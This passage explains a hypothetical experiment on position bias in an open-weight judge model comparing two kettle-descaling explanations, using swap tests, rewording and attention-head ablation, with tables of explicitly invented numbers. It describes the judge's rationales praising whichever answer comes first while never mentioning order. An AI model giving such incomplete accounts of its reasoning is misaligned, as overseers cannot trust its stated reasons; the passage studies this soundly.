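Suppose an open-weight judge compares two explanations of how to descale a kettle, P and Q, and writes a rationale before each verdict. Its output can vary between runs because it samples its words, so researchers run each set-up 100 times. They also test the judge with the attention heads that contributed most to position bias on other comparisons removed, and separately with the same number of random heads removed. They choose the position-bias heads by measuring the effect of removing them, because Mukherjee and Sitaram found that direct attribution scores correlated only weakly (0.31) with that effect. The numbers below are invented.

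| Set-up | Chose P when P came first | Chose P when P came second | Effect of order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited judge | 78 | 30 | 48 points |
| Instructions reworded | 76 | 31 | 45 points |
| Position heads removed | 66 | 41 | 25 points |
| Random heads removed | 77 | 30 | 47 points |

The unedited judge's rationales usually describe whichever explanation comes first as clearer, and none mentions order. Each effect in the last column has a standard error of 6 to 7 points, so the drop to 25 is probably not due to chance. The researchers should still repeat the control with several random sets of heads.

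The next table lists what these results and some alternatives would permit the researchers to conclude.

| Result | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| Reversing the answers changes the choice far more than rewording does | Order affected the choice between P and Q |
| Rewording changes the choice just as much | P and Q may be nearly tied, with order one of many small influences |
| The rationales say that order influenced the choice | The judge disclosed the influence in those runs |
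| The rationales omit order although it affected the choice | The rationales are incomplete |
| The rationales call P clearer in one order and Q clearer in the other | At least one of the two descriptions is wrong |
| Removing position heads reduces the effect of order, and removing random heads does not | The position heads carry part of the effect in this comparison |
| Both removals reduce it equally | Removing any heads disrupts the judge, so the position heads may have no special role |
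| Neither removal reduces it | These heads don't explain the effect, but the swap result still stands |

In this example, the swap and the rationales are enough to show that the stated reasons are unreliable. The ablation adds evidence that the judge used these heads when order influenced its choice, because the researchers removed something the judge had computed itself instead of adding a vector. About half of the order effect remains after the removal. The researchers would still need the two separate removals described earlier to learn whether the heads acted during the rationale or at the verdict.
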